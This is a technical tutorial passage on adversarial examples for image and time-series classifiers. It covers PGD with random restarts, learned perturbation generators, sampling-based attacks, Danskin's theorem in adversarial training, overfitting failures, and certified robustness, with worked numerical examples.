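If PGD always starts at x, it is a deterministic policy, since the same labelled input always gives the same output. Starting at a random point of S(x) makes it a randomised policy, because the starting point determines which local maximum the attack climbs to.

Suppose the loss has two peaks, 1.4 at δ = −0.2 and 1.0 at δ = 0.1, with a valley between them at −0.05. PGD with small steps always finds the lower peak when it starts from 0. A uniformly random start between −0.3 and 0.3 lands to the left of the valley with probability 0.25/0.6, or 5/12, in which case PGD finds the higher peak. Random starts therefore raise the average loss from 1.0 to about 1.17. They help only when the search is incomplete, so this is consistent with the earlier result on randomising against a fixed classifier.

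Running PGD from several random starts and keeping the point with the highest loss gives another randomised policy. An extra start can raise the loss but cannot lower it, because the earlier points remain available. In the example, five starts find the higher peak with probability 1 − (7/12)⁵, or about 93%.

To measure accuracy, however, one should count an input as misclassified if any run fooled the classifier, because keeping only the point with the highest loss can miss an error. For example, with three classes, one run might find a point where the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.30. The prediction is correct, and the loss is 0.92. If another run finds a point where the correct class gets 0.45 and one other class gets 0.55, the prediction is wrong even though the loss is only 0.80.

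### What 100,000 restarts found

Mądry and colleagues explored the loss inside S(x) by running PGD from 100,000 uniformly random starting points for each of five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. They continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each example clustered tightly, without outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

The maxima were about as far apart as two random points of the ball would be on average, which for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius is a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 (ignoring the limits on pixel values). Their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles. On the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. Some successful perturbations even pointed against the gradient at x, so the one-step approximation would have predicted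 a fall in the loss.

These findings suggest that PGD usually does about as well from one random start as from another. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack based only on gradients will find much better maxima than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

The restarts provide little evidence about such maxima. If a share q of starting points led to one, the chance of missing it 100,000 times would be (1 − q)^100,000, which is below 5% only when q is above about 0.00003. In 3,072 dimensions, a region nearly as wide as S(x) can occupy a far smaller share of its volume. A box inside S(x) with sides 99% as long as the full sides takes up only 0.99^3,072 of the volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The restarts would therefore almost certainly have missed a peak that PGD could reach from every point of that box and from nowhere else. They also all used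 the same search method and covered only a handful of images.

Mądry and colleagues compare the clustering of these values to network training, where the loss is commonly believed to have many local minima of similar value. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, doubt the comparison. Training adjusts far more parameters than it needs, which is thought to make good solutions easy to find, whereas an attack can adjust only the values of one input. They conclude that the search for a perturbation lacks the favourable loss landscape of training.

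Accuracy is a more sensitive test than the loss, because a small rise in loss can change the prediction for an image near the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network was 93.2% accurate under 40 steps of PGD from one start. Its accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The 40-step attack from one start therefore missed errors on nearly 4% of the digits. On CIFAR-10, increasing the steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

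Random search is much weaker than gradient-based search. Jiang and colleagues tried 100,000 uniformly random perturbations on each CIFAR-10 test image, at a radius of 0.031. This lowered the accuracy of one of their robust networks from 85.84% to 82.67%, whereas 100 gradient steps lowered it to 47.72%.

### Networks that output a perturbation

A network, called a generator, can learn a policy because the search problems for different inputs resemble one another. To train it, the attacker holds the classifier fixed, passes the generator's output through the classifier, and uses backpropagation to adjust the generator.

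Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained such generators to make a classifier predict a chosen class. Their objective adds β times the distance between the original and altered images to the difference between the classifier's output and a target output. The target keeps the classifier's own ranking of the other classes and moves the chosen class to the top, so training needs no labels. On MNIST, three generator designs succeeded 62% to 69% of the time with β = 0.010 and 89% to 96% of the time with β = 0.001, but the altered digits looked less like the originals at the lower weight.

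This kind of penalty does not limit the perturbation of any single image, so these generators are not attack policies over a fixed S(x), and their success rates cannot be compared with those of PGD at a given radius. Later generators enforce a limit by returning x + ε·tanh(G(x)), where G is the network's raw output. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value can change by more than ε. The resulting images still need clipping to the valid pixel range.

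A generator also becomes specialized to the classifier it is trained against. One of Baluja and Fischer's generators succeeded on 82.5% of digits against that classifier, but on only 8% to 29% against four others, including one with the same design and different starting weights. Training a generator against three classifiers at once raised the success rate to 35% and 64% on the two classifiers not used in training.

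This is a serious problem if the generator has to work during adversarial training, when the classifier changes at every update. Jiang and colleagues trained both networks together on CIFAR-10 and varied the generator's input. When the generator received only the image, the resulting classifier had 94.53% accuracy on clean images and 0.01% under 20 steps of PGD. When it also received the classifier's current gradient at that image, accuracy under the same attack was 51.17%. A version that took two steps, with a fresh gradient for the second, gave 54.32%. The gradient contains information about the classifier's current state and, because computing it uses the correct label, about the label too. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two kinds of information.

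The learned attacks were strong for the amount of computation they used. The one-gradient generator reduced the accuracy of the classifier trained with it to 49.68%, which made it a stronger attack than 20 steps of PGD but weaker than 100 steps (47.72%). The two-step generator reduced its own classifier's accuracy to 52.71%, compared with 52.12% for 100 steps of PGD. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) describes a related design in which a recurrent network, which reuses its earlier results, sets the direction and size of each update.

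*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) used the tanh formula above to train generators against frozen two-class classifiers of time series, such as records of electricity use. It compared the generators with the one-step method and with ten steps of iterative FGSM, which is essentially PGD from a fixed start, by fooling rate, the share of series whose predicted class changed. Iterative FGSM had the highest rate on six of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and a learned attack had the highest on the other three. The rates for learned attacks are somewhat flattering because each is the best result among several generator designs.

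Their results also give a reason to be cautious about gradient attacks. Against one classifier of household electricity records, the one-step method changed 36% of predictions, iterative FGSM only 11%, and a generator applied repeatedly 67%. The experiments used radii between 0.3 and 0.4, but the published results do not give the radius for each comparison. If all three attacks used the same radius, iterative FGSM missed most of the successful perturbations available to it.

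### Two sources of shortfall in a learned policy

Let Π be the generator's policy class and π the policy it ends up with. Its shortfall is the sum of two parts:

E[ L*(x, y) ] − R(θ, π) = ( E[ L*(x, y) ] − sup over π′ in Π of R(θ, π′) ) + ( sup over π′ in Π of R(θ, π′) − R(θ, π) ).

The first bracket is the restricted-class gap from earlier. The second is what training failed to find within the class.

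The method of Baronov and colleagues clearly shows the first part of the shortfall. After training, they replace tanh with the sign function, so every value moves by exactly ε. In the example with one peak at δ = 0.1, such a policy can return only −0.3 or 0.3. The highest loss it can reach is 0.2, which is 0.8 below the maximum, and further training cannot reduce this gap. A generator that keeps tanh can represent δ = 0.1, but if training stops when its output is 0.05, the loss is 0.95 and the second part of the shortfall is 0.05. The sign function may still help on their data, because the loss often rises all the way to the edge of the ball.

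One of Baluja and Fischer's generators may illustrate the second part. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it added nearly the same perturbation, a faint piece of a soccer ball, to every picture. The generator received each photograph as input, so its design did not require a universal perturbation, but training apparently led to one.

The error from too little training data also falls in the second bracket, because a generator can do well on its training inputs and poorly on new ones. One of Baronov and colleagues' datasets has 50 series for training and 150 for testing.

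They offer a theorem that bounds both parts of the shortfall, but the bound on the first is wrong. According to the theorem, a generator that can come within η of a best perturbation falls short by at most a constant times η², where the constant measures how sharply the loss curves. The proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss is δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.3. There is no curvature, so the bound is zero, yet a generator that returns 0.29 instead of 0.3 falls short by 0.01. The bound is valid when the best perturbation lies strictly inside the ball, because the gradient is zero at that point, but at the edge the loss can fall in proportion to η.

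A generator can also learn by copying another attack. Baronov and colleagues ran iterative FGSM once on the training series, stored its perturbations, and trained a second network to reproduce them with the smallest squared error. This training needs no further access to the classifier's gradients, but minimising squared error pushes the network's output towards the average perturbation for similar inputs. If the stored attack moves half of a group of very similar inputs by +0.3 and the other half by −0.3, the network with the smallest error moves them all by about 0, which may not fool the classifier on any of them.

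### Sampling perturbations

Another approach draws perturbations from a probability distribution that favours high losses. Robey and colleagues justify it by rewriting the inner maximisation. Let λ(δ | x, y) be a probability density over the permitted changes. Then

E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = sup over λ of E[ average of L(θ, x + δ, y) when δ is drawn from λ(· | x, y) ].

The right-hand side is linear in λ, even when the loss has many local maxima in δ. Robey and colleagues write a maximum on the right, but in general it is only a supremum, because a density cannot put all its probability on one point. In the one-peak example, no density reaches an average loss of 1, though drawing δ evenly from 0.05 to 0.15 gives 0.983 and drawing it evenly from 0.09 to 0.11 gives 0.9993.

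They derive the best density when there is a limit on how sharply it may peak:

λ(δ | x, y) = max( 0, L(θ, x + δ, y) − μ ) / γ.

The density is zero for perturbations whose loss is below μ, and for the rest it is proportional to how far their loss exceeds μ. The constant γ scales the density so that it integrates to 1. As μ approaches the highest loss, the samples concentrate on the worst perturbations. But sampling from a sharply peaked density is as hard as finding the peak, so Robey and colleagues set μ = 0, which makes the density proportional to the loss.

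That choice can be weak. In the example, the density with μ = 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98, while the density with μ = 0 has an average loss of about 0.81, barely above the unaltered input's loss of 0.8.

To draw samples they use Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with random noise:

δ ← Proj( δ + α·sign( ∇ log L(θ, x + δ, y) + √(2αT)·ξ ) ).

Here Proj keeps δ within its limits, ξ is random noise, and the "temperature" T controls the noise's strength. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the update is exactly PGD, because the gradients of the loss and its logarithm have the same signs. The algorithm listed in the same paper omits the sign function, which gives a different update, so anyone reproducing the results needs to check which version the code uses. With either version, a short run may not produce samples from the intended density.

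Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with this sampler and tested them with 20 steps of PGD. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 48.1% after ordinary PGD training. But their method also adjusts the weight on clean accuracy during training. When they kept that weight fixed, robust accuracy ranged from 45.7% to 49.5%, depending on its value. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the adjustment, and the case for sampling as a better inner maximisation is weak.

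Robey and colleagues point out that training does not require finding the worst perturbation, because the average loss over perturbations drawn from suitable densities can come as close as desired to the adversarial risk. Someone testing a finished classifier should instead keep the worst of many draws, because their average understates what the attacker can do.

### Cost and signs of failure

The main cost is usually the number of gradients, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass through the classifier.

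| Method | Work for one input |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 gradient |
| PGD with 20 steps | 20 gradients |
| PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts | 2,000 gradients |
| Generator that sees only the input | 1 generator pass |
| Generator that also sees the gradient | 1 gradient, 1 generator pass |
| Two-step generator | 2 gradients, 2 generator passes |
| Langevin sampling with 20 steps | 20 gradients per draw |

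Jiang and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data on a single graphics card. Ordinary training took 107 seconds and training against ten steps of PGD took 1,311. Training took 618 seconds with the one-gradient generator and 805 with the two-step generator, including the time spent updating the generator.

For an attack on a finished classifier, training the generator can take more computation than it saves. Baronov and colleagues trained theirs for up to 200 passes through the data. With 180 training series, that is up to 36,000 gradient computations for a one-step generator, whereas ten steps of iterative FGSM on the 180 test series need 1,800. Training a generator is worthwhile only if the attacker has thousands of series to alter or needs each perturbation very quickly.

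Every failure described here makes the classifier look more robust than it is, but each has different signs. If a single step overshoots, the loss is higher at some shorter step in the same direction, and checking the loss at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the radius will often reveal this. If PGD has too few steps, the loss is still rising at the end. If the steps are too large, the loss rises and falls from one step to the next. If different starts give widely different results, one start is not enough.

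Similar results from every start are weaker evidence that PGD is working, since it may be stuck at all of them. For example, if a classifier rounds its inputs to a few levels before the first layer, small changes usually leave the loss exactly the same. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and PGD returns its starting point. A loss that stays constant throughout the run is a sign of this problem.

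One can check a generator by running a few PGD steps from its output on inputs it did not train on. The average rise in loss, if any, is a lower bound on the generator's total shortfall. It is harder to tell whether the shortfall comes from the network's design or its training, because a larger generator can represent more policies and may also be easier to train. For a sampler, the gap between the average loss and the highest loss across draws shows how much the result depends on chance. Running the same few PGD steps from the draw with the highest loss tests whether there is a higher loss nearby.

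## Training the classifier against the policy

An attack computed for one classifier weakens as training changes θ, because the worst points of S(x) move. Adversarial training therefore computes a new attack at every update. The altered inputs then depend on θ, but this dependence does not affect the gradient in θ if the attack is exact and the worst point is unique. Practical attacks are inexact, however, and training can exploit their errors.

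### The training loop

Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives the algorithm in a form that works with any attack. Here π_θ is the policy that the attack produces against the classifier with parameters θ, and s is the step size of the update.

1. Draw a batch of n labelled inputs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) from the training set.
2. Compute zᵢ = π_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ) for each input, for example by running PGD with the current θ.
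3. Hold every zᵢ fixed and compute g, the average of ∇θL(θ, zᵢ, yᵢ) over the batch.
4. Replace θ by θ − s·g.
5. Return to step 1 and attack the next batch with the new θ.

Holding zᵢ fixed means treating the altered images as ordinary data. In most software, the programmer has to request this explicitly. Otherwise, backpropagation may also differentiate through the attack's steps, which uses more memory and can change the update.

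With seven-step PGD, each batch needs seven gradients with respect to the inputs and one with respect to the parameters, whereas ordinary training needs only the parameter gradient. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) reduce this computation in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* by using ordinary training for the initial phase, where they found the attack redundant.

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that the gradients are also larger and more variable than in ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. It proposes limiting how much each input contributes to the batch's average gradient.

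Many image networks contain batch normalisation (BatchNorm) layers, which during training rescale their inputs using averages over the batch. The loss on one image then depends on how the attacker alters the other images in the batch, so solving the inner maximisation separately for each image is only an approximation.

### One update of the linear classifier

Take the earlier linear classifier with w = (2, −1), the positive example x = (0.5, 0.2) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The best policy moves x to (0.2, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1. Let the loss be the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes:

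L = ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x′).

At m = −0.1 the loss is 0.744, and its derivative with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or about −0.525. With the altered input held fixed, the gradient in w is

−0.525 × (0.2, 0.5) = (−0.105, −0.262).

Subtracting this gradient with a step size of 1 gives w = (2.105, −0.738). Neither weight has changed sign, so the best policy still returns (0.2, 0.5). The margin at that point is now about +0.05, and the worst-case loss has fallen to 0.667.

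For a linear classifier we can check this update against the exact answer, because the worst-case margin has a closed form, y(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). Putting that into the logistic loss and differentiating with respect to w gives

−0.525 × (yx − ε·sign(w)) = −0.525 × (0.5 − 0.3, 0.2 + 0.3),

which is the same vector.

Here the policy depends on w only through the signs of the weights, so a small change in w does not move the altered input. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best policy is x − yεw/‖w‖, so the altered input does move, but the extra term in the gradient is still zero. When w turns slightly, the altered input moves along the edge of the ball, at right angles to the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the loss does not change to first order.

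### Danskin's theorem

The same reasoning extends to other losses. For one labelled input (x, y), let φ(θ) be the highest loss in S(x), and let z* be a point that attains it at the current θ. For any other parameters θ′, z* is still in S(x), so φ(θ′) ≥ L(θ′, z*, y). The difference between the two sides is therefore smallest at θ′ = θ, where it is zero. If both sides are differentiable there, the difference has zero gradient, so their gradients are equal.

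Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, covers cases where φ may not be differentiable. It requires:

- a closed and bounded perturbation set that does not change with θ;
- a loss that is continuous in θ and x′ together, and differentiable in θ for every x′ in S(x);
- a gradient ∇θL that is also continuous in θ and x′ together.

Under these conditions, the rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction h is

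φ′(θ; h) = max over worst points z of h·∇θL(θ, z, y).

If there is only one worst point z*, then φ is differentiable and ∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, z*, y). The gradient for a batch is the average of these gradients over its inputs.

Many ordinary networks violate the differentiability condition because they use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which has a corner at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training never lands exactly on a corner, because the corners have zero volume. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a more general version of the theorem, which replaces the single gradient with a set of generalised gradients.

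When the attacker chooses probability distributions, the set of permitted choices may not be compact. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) trains against a distribution of perturbations for each input. In one version, a network takes the input and produces the distribution. Because compactness can fail, the paper needs extra assumptions to justify the same loop. The earlier one-peak example illustrates the difficulty, since densities could come arbitrarily close to the highest loss but none attained it.

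### When several perturbations tie

With more than one worst point, the gradient at one of them may point the wrong way. Let the parameters be θ₁ and θ₂, and let the loss be

L = θ₁ + 2δθ₂, with |δ| ≤ 1.

The worst-case loss is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At θ = (0, 0) the loss is 0 for every δ, so every δ is a worst case. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of size 0.1 against it leads to (−0.1, −0.2). The loss falls to −0.5 at δ = 1 but rises to 0.3 at δ = −1, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.3. A smaller step does not help, because a step of size s always raises the worst-case loss by 3s. Lowering θ₁ alone would have reduced the loss at every δ.

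Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary of Danskin's theorem that a nonzero gradient at any worst point gives a descent direction. They show that φ rises along the gradient and conclude that it must fall in the opposite direction. This holds for a differentiable function, but φ can have a corner. In the example, φ rises at rate 5 along (1, 2) and at rate 3 along (−1, −2).

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the corollary and proposed a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, DDi takes a finite set of adversarial examples and searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the toy problem, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Weighting them equally gives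 (1, 0), and a step in the opposite direction lowers θ₁ without changing θ₂.

It is less clear how often such ties occur in practice. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher reports the same widely separated maxima with similar losses that Mądry and colleagues found, and takes this as a sign that worst points are typically not unique. But similar losses are not exact ties. The function φ is locally Lipschitz, so it is differentiable except on a set of parameters with zero volume, and wherever it is differentiable, every exact worst point gives the correct gradient.

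Near-ties still matter because training takes steps of finite size. When θ₂ = 0.01 in the toy problem, δ = 1 is the only worst point and the gradient is correct, but the step lowers the worst-case loss only if its size is below about 0.013. A larger step overshoots the corner at θ₂ = 0.

Latorre and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with smooth activation functions and no BatchNorm, which fit the theory's conditions. They found that DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. For networks with ReLU and BatchNorm, ordinary PGD training performed better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, a co-author, says in his lecture that the missing descent guarantee does not seem to matter in practice. DDi also needs several attacks and parameter gradients where the ordinary loop needs one of each. The counterexample disproves the corollary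 but gives little reason to replace PGD in commonly used networks.

### When the attack misses the worst point

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the attack finds a worst point, which PGD does not guarantee. Suppose S(x) contains two points, A and B, with losses 1 + (θ − 1)² and 1 + θ². At θ = 1, A has loss 1 and B has loss 2. If the attack returns A, the gradient is zero and training stops with a worst-case loss of 2, even though both points have a loss of 1.25 at θ = 0.5. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes the same kind of stall.

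Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. This is correct, but the guarantee then covers only that weaker attacker, and the update can leave the loss elsewhere in S(x) unchanged or raise it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD and relies instead on the experience that training seems to produce robustness, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

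Differentiating through a weak attack includes the extra term, which is no longer zero, but does not reliably correct for the attack's weakness. Training then minimises the loss at whichever point the attack returns. This could lower the training loss by changing the classifier so that the attack returns harmless points, without making the classifier more robust.

### The results of 2017

Experiments by Mądry and colleagues were the main early evidence that the loop works despite these gaps. They trained classifiers against 40 steps of PGD on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily, and the classifiers reached the robust accuracies given earlier, 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10.

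Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. On MNIST the difference was only 0.4 points.

Robust training also needed larger networks. A boundary that keeps whole perturbation sets on the correct side can be much more complicated than one that only separates the original points. Small networks that could learn the clean images failed to converge when trained against PGD, and wider ones reached a lower adversarial loss. A high training loss may therefore mean the network is too small, even if the attack and the code are correct.

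### Training on an outdated policy

It is tempting to save time by computing the altered inputs once and reusing them. Training on a stored policy π₀ solves

min over θ of R(θ, π₀),

which lets the classifier move last. The classifier only has to do well on one altered copy of the data, while a real attacker would respond to the new parameters.

The linear example shows how this goes wrong. If training keeps using the stored point (0.2, 0.5), every update moves w in the direction of that vector. Once the updates add up to four times the vector, w is (2.8, 1.0). The margin at the stored point is then 1.06, so the loss there is 0.30. But the second weight is now positive, so the best attack lowers the second coordinate instead of raising it. The new worst point is (0.2, −0.1), with a margin of 0.46 and a loss of 0.49.

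Mądry and colleagues measured how much an attack's effect depends on the network it is computed against. Seven-step PGD computed against their robust CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack computed against a separately trained robust copy reduced it only to 64.2%, and against an ordinarily trained copy only to 86.0%, barely below the accuracy on clean images. These tests used a finished network, so they do not measure the effect of training on old attacks, but they suggest that perturbations stored at the start of training, when the network is not yet robust, would soon be almost harmless.

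If the classifier is learning to resist only the stored perturbations, its accuracy on the stored versions of the training images climbs towards clean accuracy, while its accuracy on the same images under a fresh attack stays low. A stored perturbation can still be a starting point if the attack then takes further steps using the current gradient.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on fresh attacks can also fail if each attack takes only one step. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks over the same S(x).

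In a CIFAR-10 example from Cevher's lecture, a network trained against the fast gradient sign method had an accuracy of 42.64% under ten steps of PGD at its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), but only 1.49% by the end of training. Its final accuracy was 0.00% under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Accuracy under the one-step attack did not reveal the problem, since it was 94.26% at the best checkpoint and 94.22% at the end.

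The cause is the overshooting described earlier. Training lowers the loss at the far end of the attack's single step. It can do so by making the classifier robust, or by changing the loss so that it peaks partway along the step and then falls. In the second case, the worst point never enters the training data.

Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training gave some protection against multi-step attacks at small radii, where the loss is closer to linear, but none at the usual CIFAR-10 radius. They also described networks that classify one-step adversarial examples more accurately than the original images, an effect known as label leaking, and suggested that it is a sign that the network is too small.

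That effect is a useful warning sign, because S(x) contains x and accuracy under the best attack therefore can't exceed accuracy on clean images. In Cevher's example, clean accuracy was 81.96% at the best checkpoint and 75.43% at the end, so the one-step attack was making images easier to classify in both cases. The effect was already present at the best checkpoint, when the network was still considerably robust to PGD.

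A safer check is to run ten or more steps of PGD on a few hundred images after every pass through the data. If accuracy on the attacked images collapses while the training loss keeps falling, one can go back to the last good checkpoint and continue with a stronger attack, such as one that takes several shorter steps.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. In Cevher's figures for training against ten-step PGD, test accuracy under that attack fell from 46.74% at the best checkpoint to 39.90% at the last. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.71% to 83.21%, so someone tracking it alone would have missed the decline.

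Running PGD on the training images distinguishes robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, the network resists PGD on those images and fails only on new ones, whereas after catastrophic overfitting, PGD defeats it on both.

The choice of attack can also hide the decline. Under APGD, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, from 44.36% to 42.62%. But an attacker may use whichever method works, and 40-step PGD reduced the last checkpoint's accuracy to 39.45%, so APGD must have missed some of the errors that PGD found.

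The simplest remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. It should be chosen on a separate validation set, because picking the best of many checkpoints on the test set makes the reported accuracy too high. He, Liu and colleagues (2023) address both overfitting and the oscillation of accuracy during training. After each pass through the data, their method interpolates the current parameters with those from earlier in training.

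### When the attacker maximises the wrong loss

Training usually uses cross-entropy as a surrogate loss in place of the 0–1 loss, which has zero gradient almost everywhere. This is a sound choice for the defender because every error has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, as noted earlier. But it can mislead the attacker, because a correct prediction can have a higher cross-entropy than an error. In the earlier three-class example, a correct prediction had a loss of 0.92 and an error had a loss of 0.80, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the correctly classified point.

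The possible mismatch grows with the number of classes. A correct prediction among K classes gives the right class a probability above 1/K, so its cross-entropy can be anything below ln K. For ten classes that limit is 2.3, over three times ln 2, the smallest loss an error can have. With two classes there is no mismatch, because the cross-entropy is above ln 2 exactly when the prediction is wrong.

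Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give the two sides different objectives. Let h_j(x′) be the network's score for class j. For each wrong class j, the attacker looks for the point of S(x) with the largest value of

h_j(x′) − h_y(x′),

and then keeps the point where this difference is largest over all wrong classes. The defender minimises cross-entropy at that point. They call the method BETA, for "best targeted attack".

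An exact solution to the attacker's problem causes an error whenever one is possible. If some point of S(x) is misclassified, counting ties as errors, a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one there. The largest difference over S(x) between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score is therefore zero or more. The attacker keeps a point with this largest difference, so that point is misclassified too. In the three-class example, the largest difference is 0.20 at the point that causes an error and −0.29 at the other, so BETA picks the point that causes the error.

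The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker may pass over a point where the defender's cross-entropy is higher. If the attacker's search is exact, the average cross-entropy at BETA's points, divided by ln 2, is still an upper bound on the share of inputs that an attack can get misclassified. However, Danskin's theorem no longer justifies holding those points fixed when computing the gradient in θ, because they are not chosen to maximise the defender's loss. The gradient may therefore be missing a term for how the points change with θ.

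Cevher's lecture compares the methods on CIFAR-10. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training that add terms to the training loss. The last column shows the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks, which is the tightest upper bound these attacks provide on true robust accuracy.

| Training method | Ten-step PGD, best → last | Lowest of five attacks, best → last |
|---|---|---|
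| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74% → 39.90% | 43.64% → 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 47.85% → 42.31% | 43.34% → 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 49.08% → 41.12% | 44.81% → 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67% → 45.39% | 44.32% → 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96% → 48.67% | 45.27% → 45.25% |

Cevher concludes that BETA avoids robust overfitting. The decline is much smaller, although the 20-step version still loses 1.3 points under PGD. At the best checkpoints, ten-step BETA is only 0.7 points ahead of PGD on the stricter measure, so its main advantage is that one need not choose the stopping time carefully. BETA also requires more computation because, as written, it runs a separate search for each wrong class. On CIFAR-10, that means nine searches per image, with 90 gradients instead of 10.

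### What a low surrogate loss guarantees

Even with two classes and an exact attacker, nearly minimising the surrogate loss may not nearly minimise the number of errors. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* examines when minimising one does minimise the other. A surrogate is "adversarially consistent" for a data distribution if bringing the worst-case surrogate loss towards its minimum always brings the worst-case error rate towards its minimum. No convex loss, including the logistic loss, has this property for every distribution.

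The standard counterexample spreads both labels evenly over the interval from −ε to ε. Let the classifier's score be 0.01 everywhere except at 0, where it is −0.01. The attacker can move every positive example to 0 and keep every negative example away from 0, so the classifier gets every example wrong, while a constant classifier would get only half wrong. Yet the classifier's worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, close to the lowest possible value of ln 2, or 0.693, which no classifier can beat because the labels are equally common at every point.

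The trouble arises where the labels remain evenly mixed after the best attack. Suppose instead that, on the data moved by a best attack, one label always makes up at least 3/4 of the examples at each point. The paper's bound for the logistic loss then works out as

excess error ≤ 20 × excess loss,

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest attainable worst-case value. An excess loss of 0.005 allows at most 10 extra percentage points of error. If the majority is only 55%, the factor rises to about 520, and the bound says almost nothing unless the excess loss is tiny.

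Some nonconvex losses avoid the dependence on the data. One is a ramp that equals 1 for scores on the wrong side of zero and falls linearly to 0 at some positive score ρ. With this loss, the excess error is at most the excess loss for any distribution. But the ramp is flat for examples on the wrong side, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't help correct them. The logistic loss has a useful gradient for these examples, which is a strong practical reason to accept its weaker guarantee.

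## Judging a claim of robustness

A reported robust accuracy of 60% means that the classifier was correct on 60% of the test inputs under the attacks tried. A better policy might still fool it on some of those inputs. No policy's average loss exceeds the adversarial risk, and accuracy is 1 minus the average 0–1 loss, so the accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

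In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the adversarial risk and the loss the attack achieves. They contrast this with ordinary testing, where the test loss can just as easily be too high as too low. An attack's average loss can only err by being too low, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. A good score can mean that the classifier has few adversarial examples, or that it has many and the attack cannot find them.

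Sampling error adds to this. The bound is exact for the inputs tested, but as an estimate for the whole distribution, it has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 test images and an accuracy of 60%, or about 0.5 points with 10,000 images.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the correct label at every point of S(x). The share of test inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy, and on any set of test inputs

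certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose a method certifies 420 of 1,000 images and an attack causes errors on 450. The other 130 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 42% and 55%.

Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods, passes a range through the network in place of each single number. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each input value starts with the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, the method uses the bottom of the range where the weight is positive and the top where it is negative. It uses the opposite ends to find the highest. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The last layer then gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class, and the input is certified if all these bounds are positive.

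Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

whose score is h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, and let a positive score be correct. At x = (0.5, 0.2) the score is 0.5. With ε = 0.1, x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. So h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the score is at least 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.1. The network is correct on the whole box.

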